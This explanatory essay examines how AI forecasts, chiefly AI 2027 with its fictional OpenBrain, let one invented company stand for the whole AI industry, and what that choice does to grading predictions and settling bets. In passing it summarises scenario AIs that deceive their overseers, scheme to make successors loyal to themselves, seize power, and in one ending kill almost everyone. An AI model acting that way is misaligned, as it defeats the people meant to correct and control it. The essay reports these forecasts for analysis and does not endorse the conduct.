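# Using a Single Composite AI Developer to Represent the Industry in Forecasts

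## What a composite developer is and where forecasts use one

A composite developer is a single invented or idealised AI company that stands for several real ones in a forecast. The best-known example is OpenBrain, in the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows the company's progress month by month until its systems outperform people at every kind of mental work.

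Under the heading "Late 2025", AI 2027 introduces OpenBrain, a fictional company used to avoid singling out any existing one. It adds: "We imagine the others to be 3–9 months behind OpenBrain." This gap is OpenBrain's lead, the calendar time between one developer reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it.

From there the plot is almost entirely about OpenBrain. It trains a series of models, Agent-0 to Agent-4, and uses them to speed up its own research. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. In October a whistleblower goes to the press, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

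AI 2027 also has a composite Chinese developer, called DeepCent. Its footnotes list DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba, "and others", as the Chinese firms with strong projects, and explain that DeepCent was invented to avoid picking one of them. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. AI 2027 compares this with DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had something as good as R1 for some months before o1 came out. In the scenario, the Chinese government then draws the country's best researchers into a collective under DeepCent, so the name first refers to one leading company and later to most of a national industry. After the theft of Agent-2, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain.

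### Compute, frontier, takeoff and the progress multiplier

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI systems. The usual unit for a training run is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. "AI 2027" puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that of the fictional Agent-0 at 10^27, fifty times as much.

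The frontier is the most capable AI that exists at a given time, whoever made it and whether or not it is on sale. In the AI 2027 scenario, several public systems match or beat Agent-0 in early 2026, but OpenBrain is already using Agent-1 internally. In 2027 it does not release Agent-2 or the full Agent-3, so the public's idea of the frontier falls months out of date.

Takeoff is the period in which AI that automates AI research speeds up AI progress. In *AI 2027* it begins in March 2027 with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the race ending, superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) follows in December of the same year.

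To describe the speed of takeoff the authors use the AI R&D progress multiplier, the number of times faster that algorithms improve with AI help than they would without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. The measure takes in the time that experiments need as well as the thinking, but it leaves out growth in compute, which the authors hold responsible for about half of all AI progress. If compute goes on growing at its normal rate and the multiplier is m, the overall speed-up is therefore roughly

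(m + 1) / 2

With m = 10 that comes to 5.5, which the authors round to "about 5x".

The multiplier is also relative to the pace of human researchers alone. Suppose that at their pace, the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year. A multiplier of 100 would cut the halving time to 3.65 days, but only until research reached its limits. If human researchers would have reached those limits after five to ten years, AI research at that speed would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

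OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September. For August, AI 2027 compares DeepCent's multiplier of 10 with "America's 25x". The 25 must be OpenBrain's figure rather than an industry-wide one, because in July the other American companies were releasing systems that only approached what OpenBrain had in January. The scenario gives no separate multiplier for those companies before the story splits.

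### What the scenario specifies about OpenBrain and about its rivals

AI 2027 gives OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion, compute costs of $40 billion and a peak power requirement of 6 gigawatts in 2026, out of 38 gigawatts for AI worldwide. In January 2027, 200 people at the company know what Agent-2 can really do. Of these, 140 work on capabilities and 10 on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25% for experiments. In July, 25% of the public approve of the company and 60% disapprove.

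Its competitors outside China get a sentence or two at a time. These are the main places where they appear before the story splits in October 2027:

| Date in the story | OpenBrain | Competitors other than DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Builds the largest data centres in the world | Pour money into giant data centres of their own |
| Early 2026 | Answers its competitors by releasing Agent-1 | Offer several systems as good as Agent-0 or better, one of them free to download |
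| Late 2026 | Releases Agent-1-mini, ten times cheaper than Agent-1 | Seem to be catching up until this release |
| May 2027 | Must obtain security clearances for staff who work on its models | Adopt some of the same security measures |
| July 2027 | Claims to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) and releases Agent-3-mini | Release systems close to OpenBrain's automated coder of January; lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain, too late |
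| August 2027 | Has 20% of the world's AI compute | Could lose data centres to OpenBrain under a White House contingency plan |

None of these competitors has a name, a chief executive or a budget. Real AI companies appear in asides, such as a footnote on data-centre spending and a box about current research methods, but none makes a decision that affects the plot.

The July entry fits the 3–9 month lag given in the parenthesis at the start, since systems that come close in July to what OpenBrain had in January are about six months behind. The August figures are more surprising. AI 2027 gives all American companies together 70% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain 20%. The other American companies, which have almost no part in the story, therefore have 50%, two and a half times as much as OpenBrain. AI 2027 doesn't specify how many of these companies there are or how they divide their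 compute, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenBrain faces one rival of its own size or ten small ones.

### Earlier fictional companies

Forecasts used composite developers before OpenBrain. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagined a company, Magma, that trains a single model called Alex. Magma uses reinforcement learning on human feedback, in which people judge the model's work on many kinds of tasks and training strengthens the behaviour they rate highly. Cotra argued that this would reward Alex for looking safe while deceiving its judges wherever deception scored better. She also argued that once many copies of Alex were doing the world's research and humans had lost some control, seizing power would become its best strategy.

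Her argument explicitly assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this training method keeps working as models grow, and that companies take only obvious safety measures. She called the story simplified and "in this exact form" very unlikely, and she expected slower progress and more division of labour between models. But she did not think a more realistic story would change the main conclusions unless it changed one of the three assumptions. This is plausible for the number of companies, because whether human feedback rewards deception depends on how a company trains its model and hardly at all on how many other companies there are.

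A few weeks later, her colleague Holden Karnofsky (2022) also used Magma in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* He asked what a leading company should do if it expected to build transformative AI (AI that changes the world by hugely accelerating science and technology) within a year. He wrote that he discussed only the leader "purely for convenience" and would say largely the same things about other labs.

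Competitors matter more in Karnofsky's version than in Cotra's. Magma may cause a catastrophe by deploying a powerful system, but if it waits, someone less careful may cause one. Karnofsky assumes Magma has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system, which is longer than most of OpenBrain's 3–9 month range. His advice depends on Magma's lead, because a company only a few weeks ahead could not do much of the testing he recommends. He still does not name the competitors.

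Cotra and Karnofsky used the fictional company Magma as a setting for an argument about training and safety, so they did not specify its revenue, power supply or share of the world's compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues, by contrast, state that their goal is predictive accuracy. Once a forecast gives dates and quantities for a fictional company, readers can compare that company with real ones, and which of them it represents starts to matter.

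### Scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and models with one frontier

A scenario describes one path in detail. *AI 2027* describes its scenario as "one of many possible futures". A probabilistic forecast instead spreads probability over the possible outcomes. Every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, but people easily confuse scenarios with forecasts because a detailed story feels likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Someone can therefore find each step plausible and still expect events to depart from the scenario at some point.

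Something similar applies to the year in the title. In a note of November 2025 the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which arrival is as likely as not. Take a forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, with the remainder spread over later years. The mode is 2027 but the median is 2030, because only then does the running total pass one half. (The numbers are invented, but 2030 was in fact Lifland's median for the superhuman coder.)

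The probabilistic forecasts published with the story also use OpenBrain. The timelines forecast is a distribution over the date at which OpenBrain internally develops a superhuman coder. Part of it extends a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. METR's measurements cover models from several companies, so the forecast continues an industry-wide trend as the progress of one company.

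Mathematical models can make the same substitution without inventing a company at all. Write A₁, A₂ and so on for the capability of each developer's best system. The frontier F is the highest of them:

F = max(A₁, A₂, …)

A model with several developers needs an equation for each A, and it can represent one developer overtaking another or copying its methods. A model with a single frontier needs only an equation for F. It is simpler, and there is far more data to fit it to, since the best result in a given month is usually public while each company's internal progress is not. But F can rise smoothly while the leading company changes several times, and the model does not represent those changes.

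## What one developer can stand for: the leader, the average, the best of each, or the whole industry

Suppose a forecaster predicts that OpenBrain will earn $35 billion in 2026. If OpenBrain stands for the most successful real company, the prediction is correct if any one company earns that much. If it stands for a typical company, the mean across companies has to reach that figure. If it stands for the whole industry, the companies only have to earn that much combined. *AI 2027* suggests that OpenBrain stands for the most successful company, since it places the others 3–9 months behind, but not all of its predictions fit that interpretation.

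Readers can take a composite developer in four ways:

- On the leader reading, it stands for whichever real company is ahead at the time. All its values come from that one company, and they change to another company's values when the lead changes hands.
- On the average reading, it stands for a typical company and has the mean of the real companies' values.
- On the best-of-each reading, it has the highest value found at any company on every measure, so it may resemble no real company.
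- On the pooled reading, it has the whole industry's compute, staff and knowledge, as if the companies had merged.

Three invented labs show how much these four options can differ. Each lab's best model takes a coding test and a mathematics test, both marked out of 100.

| | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 90 | 60 |
| Lab B | 60 | 90 |
| Lab C | 70 | 70 |
| Average reading | 73 | 73 |
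| Best-of-each reading | 90 | 90 |

No lab has a model that scores 90 on both tests. If automating AI research required scoring at least 85 on both, the best-of-each composite could already do it, but no lab could.

If the composite represents the leader, its scores are either 90 and 60 or 60 and 90, and the forecaster has to decide which lab leads. A and B tie if the two tests count equally, and A leads if coding counts for more. C never leads, because either A or B scores at least 75 under any weighting, but the average composite resembles C more than it resembles A or B.

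The pooled reading gives no coding score for these labs. Their scores add up to 220 on a 100-point scale, and nobody can tell from them how well a model from the merged labs would do. An author can add compute, staff and revenue because they are amounts, but has to avoid counting the same revenue twice, for instance when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and the two companies share the proceeds.

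A best-of-each composite sometimes matches a real company. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) compares models from the summer of 2024 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.57 on GPQA and 0.70 on MATH. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.49 and 0.52, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.54 on GPQA and about the same as GPT-4o on MATH. Google led on both tests, so a best-of-each composite of these three companies matched Google. By the spring of 2025, FutureSearch rated Anthropic ahead in coding and OpenAI ahead on the hardest mathematics, so a composite with both strengths no longer matched any one company.

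### Where OpenBrain's numbers came from

Most of OpenBrain's finances and compute come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario by one of its co-authors. Dean assumed that OpenAI would be the leading company in 2027 and called the result an illustration of that case. He projected revenue from OpenAI's $1 billion in 2023 and roughly $4 billion in 2024. He also estimated how OpenAI divided its chips between training, experiments and customers in 2024, and projected that division forward. On these measures, OpenBrain represents the leading developer, which Dean chose in advance.

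He loosens this in two footnotes. In one, he lets readers view the projections for the leading company as applying to "the top 1-3 AI companies". In the other, he treats the AI work of Google or Meta, if either leads, as an imagined smaller company with its own revenue and costs, so that advertising income does not count.

Dean also projected how much of the world's AI compute each American developer would use at the end of 2027: OpenAI 20%, Google 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta 6%. The leader has 20%, the five developers average 13%, and together they have 65%. The top three average 16% and have 48% together. Since he gives the leading company 15–20% of the world's compute, the footnote must refer to any one of the top three, not their sum.

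Elsewhere, a single note in the scenario combines industry-wide revenue and data-centre spending with one company's valuation. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that over 2025 "AI company revenues triple, and OpenBrain valuation reaches $1T", while annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion.

A forecast for the composite can also differ widely from a forecast for the company it is based on. Dean reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, worked out how OpenBrain's revenue might reach $100 billion in mid-2027. For OpenAI at the same date, FutureSearch gave a median of $39 billion in annualised revenue, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. Most of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about AI progress. OpenBrain operates in a world where AI improves as fast as the scenario describes, whereas FutureSearch's median case for OpenAI had no AI software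 engineers on sale by mid-2027. FutureSearch marked the OpenAI forecast as superseded in June 2026.

### What economists found when one firm stood for many

Economists have argued for more than a century about whether one firm can represent an industry. Alfred Marshall introduced the representative firm in *Principles of Economics* (1890) to work out what it costs an industry to supply its goods. An economist cannot learn this from a firm picked at random, because some firms are young and growing while others are old and failing. Marshall compared firms to the trees of a forest, which grow and die while the forest changes much more slowly. His representative firm has been in business for a fairly long time with fair success, has managers of normal ability, and has normal access to the savings that come with large-scale production.

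Marshall's representative firm is close to the average reading, and it suits AI developers badly. Losing one tree hardly changes the mean of a forest of thousands, but Dean's projection has only five American developers, so the mean shifts whenever one of them has a bad year. A normal firm is also the wrong one to study for forecasting when a particular system will first be built, because the developer that builds it first will be exceptional in some way. Lionel Robbins objected to Marshall's idea more generally in 1928. He thought economists needed a representative firm no more than a representative piece of land, since the differences between firms were part of what they had to explain.

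Alan Kirman's *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) criticised the way many economists modelled all the consumers or firms in an economy as one individual making the best choice available. Kirman argued that a group of people who each choose sensibly need not behave like any single sensible person. Even if an invented individual matches the group's present choices, it may respond differently from the group when conditions change.

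A forecaster who follows only the average developer could wrongly conclude that training has stopped. Suppose a training run costs at least $10 billion, and three developers have $14 billion, $11 billion and $5 billion to spend. Two of them can train a model, and so can the average developer, which has exactly $10 billion. Investors then withdraw a fifth of each developer's money, leaving $11.2 billion, $8.8 billion and $4 billion. One real developer can still train a model, but the average developer now has $8 billion and cannot.

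Kirman also pointed out that a group of ordinary individuals can produce a pattern that only a very odd individual could produce alone. If five companies each release a model every ten weeks, evenly spaced, a new one appears every two weeks. To match that record, a composite would have to finish models five times as often as any of the companies it represents. Most awkwardly, he showed that the invented individual may prefer one policy to another when every real member of the group prefers the opposite. So a forecaster who works out which rules OpenBrain would lobby for has not shown that any real developer would want them.

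Economists who study efficiency use a rough counterpart to the best-of-each composite when they compare firms with the best practice in their industry. The method Michael Farrell proposed in 1957 is more conservative, because it compares each firm with weighted mixtures of real firms. If lab A scores 90 and 60 on two tests and lab B scores 60 and 90, an equal mixture of the two would score 75 on both. If the labs have equal resources, their results show that 75 on both tests is a reasonable standard, but not that any lab could reach 90 on both.

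For the pooled reading the question is when an economist may add up several firms' inputs and treat the totals as the inputs of one large firm. Jesus Felipe and Franklin Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, reviewed the conditions and concluded that real economies practically never meet them. A production function is a formula for how much a firm produces from given inputs. For AI developers, let Kᵢ be the compute of company i, Lᵢ its number of researchers and bᵢ the amount of useful work it gets from each unit of compute. Its research output is then

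Yᵢ = F(bᵢKᵢ, Lᵢ)

Suppose that doubling both inputs doubles the output, that each company keeps its own chips, and that researchers work wherever they add most. Then the total output of the industry is

Y = F(b₁K₁ + b₂K₂ + …, L₁ + L₂ + …)

and the industry does behave like one developer. But Fisher had proved that, with these assumptions, this works only if the companies differ in nothing except b. If they also differ in how they combine compute with researchers, no single total for compute will do.

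For example, suppose a company's output is the square root of bK × L, where K is its compute, b measures how good its methods are, and L is its number of researchers. Company A has 4 units of compute and b = 1, company B has 1 unit and b = 4, and each has 4 researchers. Each company produces 4, and the pooled formula, which uses the sum of bK and the sum of L, correctly gives 8. If 6 researchers work at A and 2 at B, the real total falls to about 7.7, but the pooled formula still gives 8. If an author counts chips without allowing for B's better methods, the formula gives about 6.3.

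The real industry does not meet these conditions. Developers differ in how well they use their chips, and outsiders can only guess by how much. Researchers do change companies, and FutureSearch lists many who left OpenAI for Anthropic or new companies, but where they go depends on loyalty, shares and contracts as well as on where they would contribute most. Adding up outputs requires all firms to make the same mix of products, but AI companies specialise. In 2025 FutureSearch put consumer subscriptions at 85% of OpenAI's annualised revenue and described Anthropic as concentrating on coding.

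Companies also duplicate each other's research. If two companies each make ten discoveries and six are the same, the industry has made 14 discoveries, not 20. A composite that pools all the discoveries and wastes no effort repeating them is more productive than the separate companies were.

Felipe and Fisher also warned against judging such a formula by how well it fits past data. A pooled production function can fit data on the value of output very well even when the conditions fail, because accounting rules tie the value of output to wages and profits.

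### How the forecasters graded AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI Futures Project published in February 2026, shows which readings they use in practice. It tests the scenario against events up to the end of 2025 and gives each numerical prediction a pace of progress. A pace of 1 means reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast.

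There were 15 such predictions, 7 of them about compute. The AI Futures Project thought that averaging them directly would give compute too much weight, because most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve. It therefore sorted the predictions into categories, worked out a typical pace for each and averaged across the categories. Depending on whether it used means or medians, the result was between 58% and 66%, which it summarised as roughly 65%. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

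The difference is large because compute growth was mostly on schedule. If the mean pace of the 7 compute predictions were exactly 1, the mean of the other 8 would have to be about 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75.

The predictions do not all concern the same company:

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality | Whose result counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue at the end of the year | $18 billion | About $20 billion | OpenAI |
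| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | OpenAI |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Largest training run | Growth beyond earlier models | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5 | Any leading company |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | A central path from the timelines model | 1.04 times the predicted pace | Whichever model did best in METR's tests |

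SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems. The task-length result depends on which forecast it is compared with, because the originally published graph had an error. Against that graph, the pace was only 0.66.

OpenAI stood in for OpenBrain on money, and the company with the highest score, which was Anthropic, stood in for it on programming ability. This best-of-each reading can only help the scenario's grade, since no single company can beat the highest score in the industry. The evidence on how AI affects the speed of AI research did not come from any one leading company. The AI Futures Project discussed a METR trial in which open-source programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed.

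The leading AI companies' combined 2025 revenue was about twice what forecasters had predicted in a separate survey, while OpenAI's revenue was only about a tenth higher than the figure in *AI 2027*. The survey and *AI 2027* came from different forecasters, so some of the contrast may be due to who was predicting. Still, someone who followed only OpenAI would have missed much of the industry's unexpected growth.

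### Grading with one company at a time

A simple formula comes close to the published grades and makes it possible to redo some of them for a single company. Count the months from the scenario's publication in early April 2025:

pace = months the scenario allows for reaching a value / months a company really took

OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation after about six months. The scenario allowed two and a half to three months, which gives a pace between 0.4 and 0.5. In comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts, Lifland gave the valuation grade as 44%. He said the 80% grade for money was the average of the revenue and valuation grades, so the revenue grade must have been about 116%. If the scenario's revenue grows at a steady rate from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion a year later, it passes $20 billion in early February 2026, and the formula gives OpenAI about 112%.

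Using OpenAI for everything would hardly change the grades for 2025. The revenue and valuation grades already use OpenAI, and GPT-4.5 is an OpenAI model. On SWE-bench, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85%, and Claude Opus 4.1 accounted for 2.5 of those 13 points, or 19%. Using an OpenAI model there could not have raised the grade, because Opus 4.1 had the best score of the period.

Using Anthropic alone leaves the programming score unchanged but sharply lowers the valuation grade. In the spring of 2026, a reader of Second Thoughts put Anthropic's valuation at about $388 billion and OpenAI's at $852 billion. The scenario starts from OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion in April 2025 and passes $388 billion within about six weeks, so Anthropic's pace is roughly 0.1, while OpenAI's is above 0.8. But Anthropic started from a far lower valuation than OpenAI and grew faster. The formula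 measures how far a company is along OpenBrain's path, so it is a poor measure of speed for a company that began well behind the starting point.

### The scenario's values for the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project gave the scenario's leading company $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation for the end of 2026. When a reader of Second Thoughts asked about the valuation, Lifland noted that the December figure in the scenario itself seemed to be $3 trillion.

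Revenue needs more care, because several figures are in circulation. Annualised revenue is the latest month's income multiplied by twelve, and in a fast-growing company it is much higher than the income of the whole year. FutureSearch estimated that OpenAI ended 2024 with $6 billion annualised after taking $3.7 billion during the year. If annualised revenue rises steadily from R₀ to R₁ over a year, the income for the year is

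(R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁ / R₀)

If annualised revenue grows from $18 billion to $55 billion over the year, the company takes in $33 billion, close to the $35 billion that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain for 2026. Dean expects revenue of $45 billion for the same year, but an annualised rate of only $50 billion at the end of it. Those two figures are inconsistent for a company that triples its revenue in a year, because it would have to finish at about $74 billion to take in $45 billion.

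By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had probably both passed $55 billion in annualized revenue. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, relied on one unnamed source for Anthropic's run rate at the end of July. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relied on unnamed sources in late September, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters's request for comment.

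OpenAI's figure is the less certain of the two. *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown by 70% in the third quarter. That is consistent with $70 billion at the end of September if annualised revenue was about $41 billion at the end of June. But in June FutureSearch put it at roughly $25 billion, which 70% growth would raise to only $42.5 billion. The $25 billion may have been out of date, since *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) already put the figure above $40 billion in mid-August.

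Valuations are further behind. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, 2026) described a round that OpenAI was still seeking. Lifland mentioned news reports in the spring of an Anthropic round at a $900 billion valuation, and another reader of Second Thoughts noted that both companies had passed $1 trillion in trading on secondary markets.

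| | Scenario, end of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $55 billion | Near $70 billion in late September (unnamed sources) | Over $65 billion at the end of July (one unnamed source) |
| Valuation | $2.5 trillion or $3 trillion | $852 billion in March; about $1.4 trillion sought in September | About $900 billion sought in spring (news reports) |

If the revenue reports are right, the prediction of $55 billion has come true on every reading. The formula for pace gives about 1.4 for Anthropic and 1.3 for OpenAI, so revenue is now well ahead of the scenario, even though capabilities fell behind its predictions in 2025. Neither company's valuation is near $2.5 trillion. Their combined valuation is about $2.3 trillion, but adding the two is doubtful even for the pooled reading, because each valuation depends partly on investors' hopes that the company will take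 customers from the other, which a merged company could not do.

The choice of company affects later forecasts as well as the grades. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a timelines update, subtitled "Uplift and Revenue", that offers new methods for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

### Settling questions about a company that does not exist

In their February grading, the forecasters put the lead among the top American companies at 0–2 months instead of the predicted 3–9, but did not name the leading company. In the comments published by the AI Futures Project, a reader asked which company it was and how they could grade the prediction without naming it. The reader also doubted that any company was in the lead, because different companies were ahead in different areas. The reply agreed with most of the reader's points but did not name a company.

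Bets on the AI 2027 scenario can't be settled without deciding which developer OpenBrain represents. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025), a play-money prediction market, defines OpenBrain as the leading American AI company at the time. If that company is a division of a larger corporation, the market will count only revenue from AI services such as Gemini subscriptions. It leaves out predictions about capital spending and power because private companies' figures are hard to check, and it avoids questions about secret internal models.

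One of the bets is that OpenBrain will have revenue of $45 billion in 2026. In February 2026 traders gave this a 70% chance. After a trader asked what the figure meant, the creator decided that it was the total from 1 January to 31 December, not the annualised rate at the end of the year. The path in *AI 2027* implies a total of about $33 billion, so the bet would fail even if events followed the scenario exactly. If Anthropic's revenue held steady at $65 billion a year from August, it would take in about $27 billion in the last five months and would need another $18 billion from the first seven.

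The market's definition also leaves open what "leading" means. If the leader is the company with the most AI revenue, the question is whether any American AI company takes in $45 billion. If the leader is the company with the best models, the answer could be no even if another company took in $45 billion. The scenario describes OpenBrain as ahead in AI that writes code and speeds up research, which hardly described OpenAI in early 2026. Perez quotes Brockman, its president, as admitting that it "wasn't even in the conversation" on coding agents.

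The writer of such a question could avoid most of these problems by specifying in advance which companies are eligible, which measure decides who leads, on what date the ranking counts, and whether every other value must come from the same company. Without a same-company requirement, the writer can take revenue from one company and a test score from another, which turns the leader reading into the best-of-each reading.

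Betting on real companies by name is simpler. A contract listed under Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* pays out separately for each company whose model reaches first place in an outside ranking before 1 January 2027. Its prices were 57% for OpenAI, 32% for xAI and 21% for DeepSeek. They add up to more than 100% because several companies can each hold first place during the year.

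## Why scenario writers use one developer

The reason *AI 2027* gives for inventing OpenBrain is that its authors did not want to single out an existing company. This explains the fictional name but not why the story follows only one American company, since Kokotajlo and his co-authors could have invented three without singling out a real one. The reasons for following only one have to be inferred from how the authors worked and from arguments that they and others made elsewhere.

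### How the authors wrote the story

Kokotajlo had already written one scenario of this kind, *What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021), which follows a single path from 2022 to 2026. He meant to continue as far as AGI, but in his post launching *AI 2027* he admits that he "chickened out". OpenAI hired him a year after the first scenario, and Alexander describes this as a further obstacle in *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), because Kokotajlo could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. The AI Futures Project describes his job at OpenAI as governance research on scenario planning. He left in mid-2024 and founded the project to write the sequel.

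The team wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025, then the next, and so on until the story ended. They then scrapped the draft and did it again. They say they weren't aiming for a particular outcome. They wrote the race ending first, then the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The slowdown ending went through several versions, and they found it harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation.

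They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies, governments or AI systems and act out a scenario turn by turn. More than 100 people gave them comments, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens of technical experts. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

Writing a scenario one period at a time is easier with few companies, although AI 2027 does not give this as a reason for using one developer. Anyone who writes the events of June 2027 has to know each company's best model, compute and security in May, and what its staff knew. Its writers also wanted the scenario to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. Each additional company would have needed its own revenue, power supply and progress multiplier, and the team would have had to work these out again when it restarted.

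### What planners want from a scenario

Companies and governments planned with scenarios long before anyone wrote them about AGI. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, drew on examples from the oil company Shell, climate research and Norwegian security policy when it wrote a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG began with 25 factors that could change important decisions and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can speed up all AI research at least threefold, and another is whether there is a clear front-runner.

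Nine such questions have 2^9 = 512 combinations of answers. CFG discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

A scenario is consistent if all its parts can be true together. CFG rejected scenarios in which the front-runner was at least a year ahead of everyone else but the US led China by less than a year, unless there was also an international agreement. If the front-runner is American, the two leads contradict each other.

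A scenario is plausible if events could realistically lead to it. CFG left out a scenario in which the United States and China enter an arms race without automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains from such research.

A scenario can be likely but not useful enough to include. CFG left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought policymakers had more to learn from cases of misuse, and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It did not consider the omitted futures unlikely.

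A story about one company passes the consistency test fairly easily because it has few parts that could conflict. An official who wants to know how to supervise a company with a dangerous model can learn from OpenBrain, but the story is much less useful to an official who has to stop four companies from racing one another, because only one company in it makes decisions.

CFG varied whether its scenarios had a clear front-runner, reasoning that a large lead could give a developer more time for alignment work and make it easier for governments to intervene. It counts a developer as a clear front-runner only if it is at least a year ahead, so OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, with its lead of 3–9 months, would not qualify. The two main variables in CFG's finished set of scenarios, *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), are how fast AI progresses and whether a single dominant actor or several competing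 ones develop advanced AI.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advise planners to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of optimising for one forecast. Language models drafted most of this RAND review under the researchers' direction. The researchers recommend scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. They want governments to plan for AGI even if they think it unlikely, as they should for a war over Taiwan. By that standard, a scenario that follows a single path is useful as long as planners also prepare for others.

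Sarma and colleagues also observe that plans made for harder scenarios often work in easier ones. A planner with time for only one scenario should therefore choose a hard one, but a single dominant developer is probably not the hard case for a regulator. In *AI 2027*, the White House gains a say in OpenBrain's decisions by expanding one contract. If three companies were equally advanced, it would need three contracts, and a company that refused to sign could overtake the other two.

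### A fictional name that readers recognise

Attributing OpenBrain's secrecy, stolen model and scheming AI to a real company would have been an accusation against that company. An invented name avoids this as long as readers do not connect it with a real company.

SE Gyges (2025), in *AGI Probably Not 2027*, calls OpenBrain a lightly fictionalised OpenAI and compares the scenario to a pitch for investors. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, and in Gyges's view it could survive only if investors believed that it would stay ahead and automate research, as OpenBrain does in the scenario. Gyges does not suspect Kokotajlo of promoting OpenAI deliberately, but thinks he cannot see beyond the company's own account of the future.

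On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the essay thought that Gyges had misread OpenBrain as an alias for OpenAI, but conceded that casual readers could easily do the same. Another defender replied that most of the main authors had never worked at OpenAI or a similar company, and that Kokotajlo held broadly the same views before he joined. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario supports the point about his views, since he published it before OpenAI hired him.

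Gyges is right that OpenBrain looks like OpenAI. Both names begin with "Open", the authors list experience at OpenAI among their sources, and Dean's compute supplement assumes that OpenAI leads in 2027. The comparison with an investor pitch is weaker. Gyges claims that DeepCent is the only competitor the story mentions, but other American companies also appear briefly. And few companies would pitch investors with a story like the race ending, in which OpenBrain's AI kills almost everyone.

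Fear of OpenAI is unlikely to be why the authors used a composite developer. One of them, Kokotajlo, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement when he left, even though he risked losing shares worth millions of dollars.

The fictional name lets the authors describe the company's secrets, motives and internal arguments without having to show that any of it is true of OpenAI. But a reader who recognises OpenAI anyway may come to believe things about it that the authors have given no evidence for.

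### How many paths a writer has to follow

Suppose a lab can race ahead or slow down at each of four stages in a story. One lab has 2^4 = 16 possible paths. Three labs have 2^3 = 8 combinations of choices at each stage, so they have 8^4 = 4,096 possible paths. A writer might be able to think through all 16 paths but could never think through all 4,096, which is a reason to follow one lab. *AI 2027* does not make this argument, but CFG had a similar problem when it cut 512 combinations to about ten.

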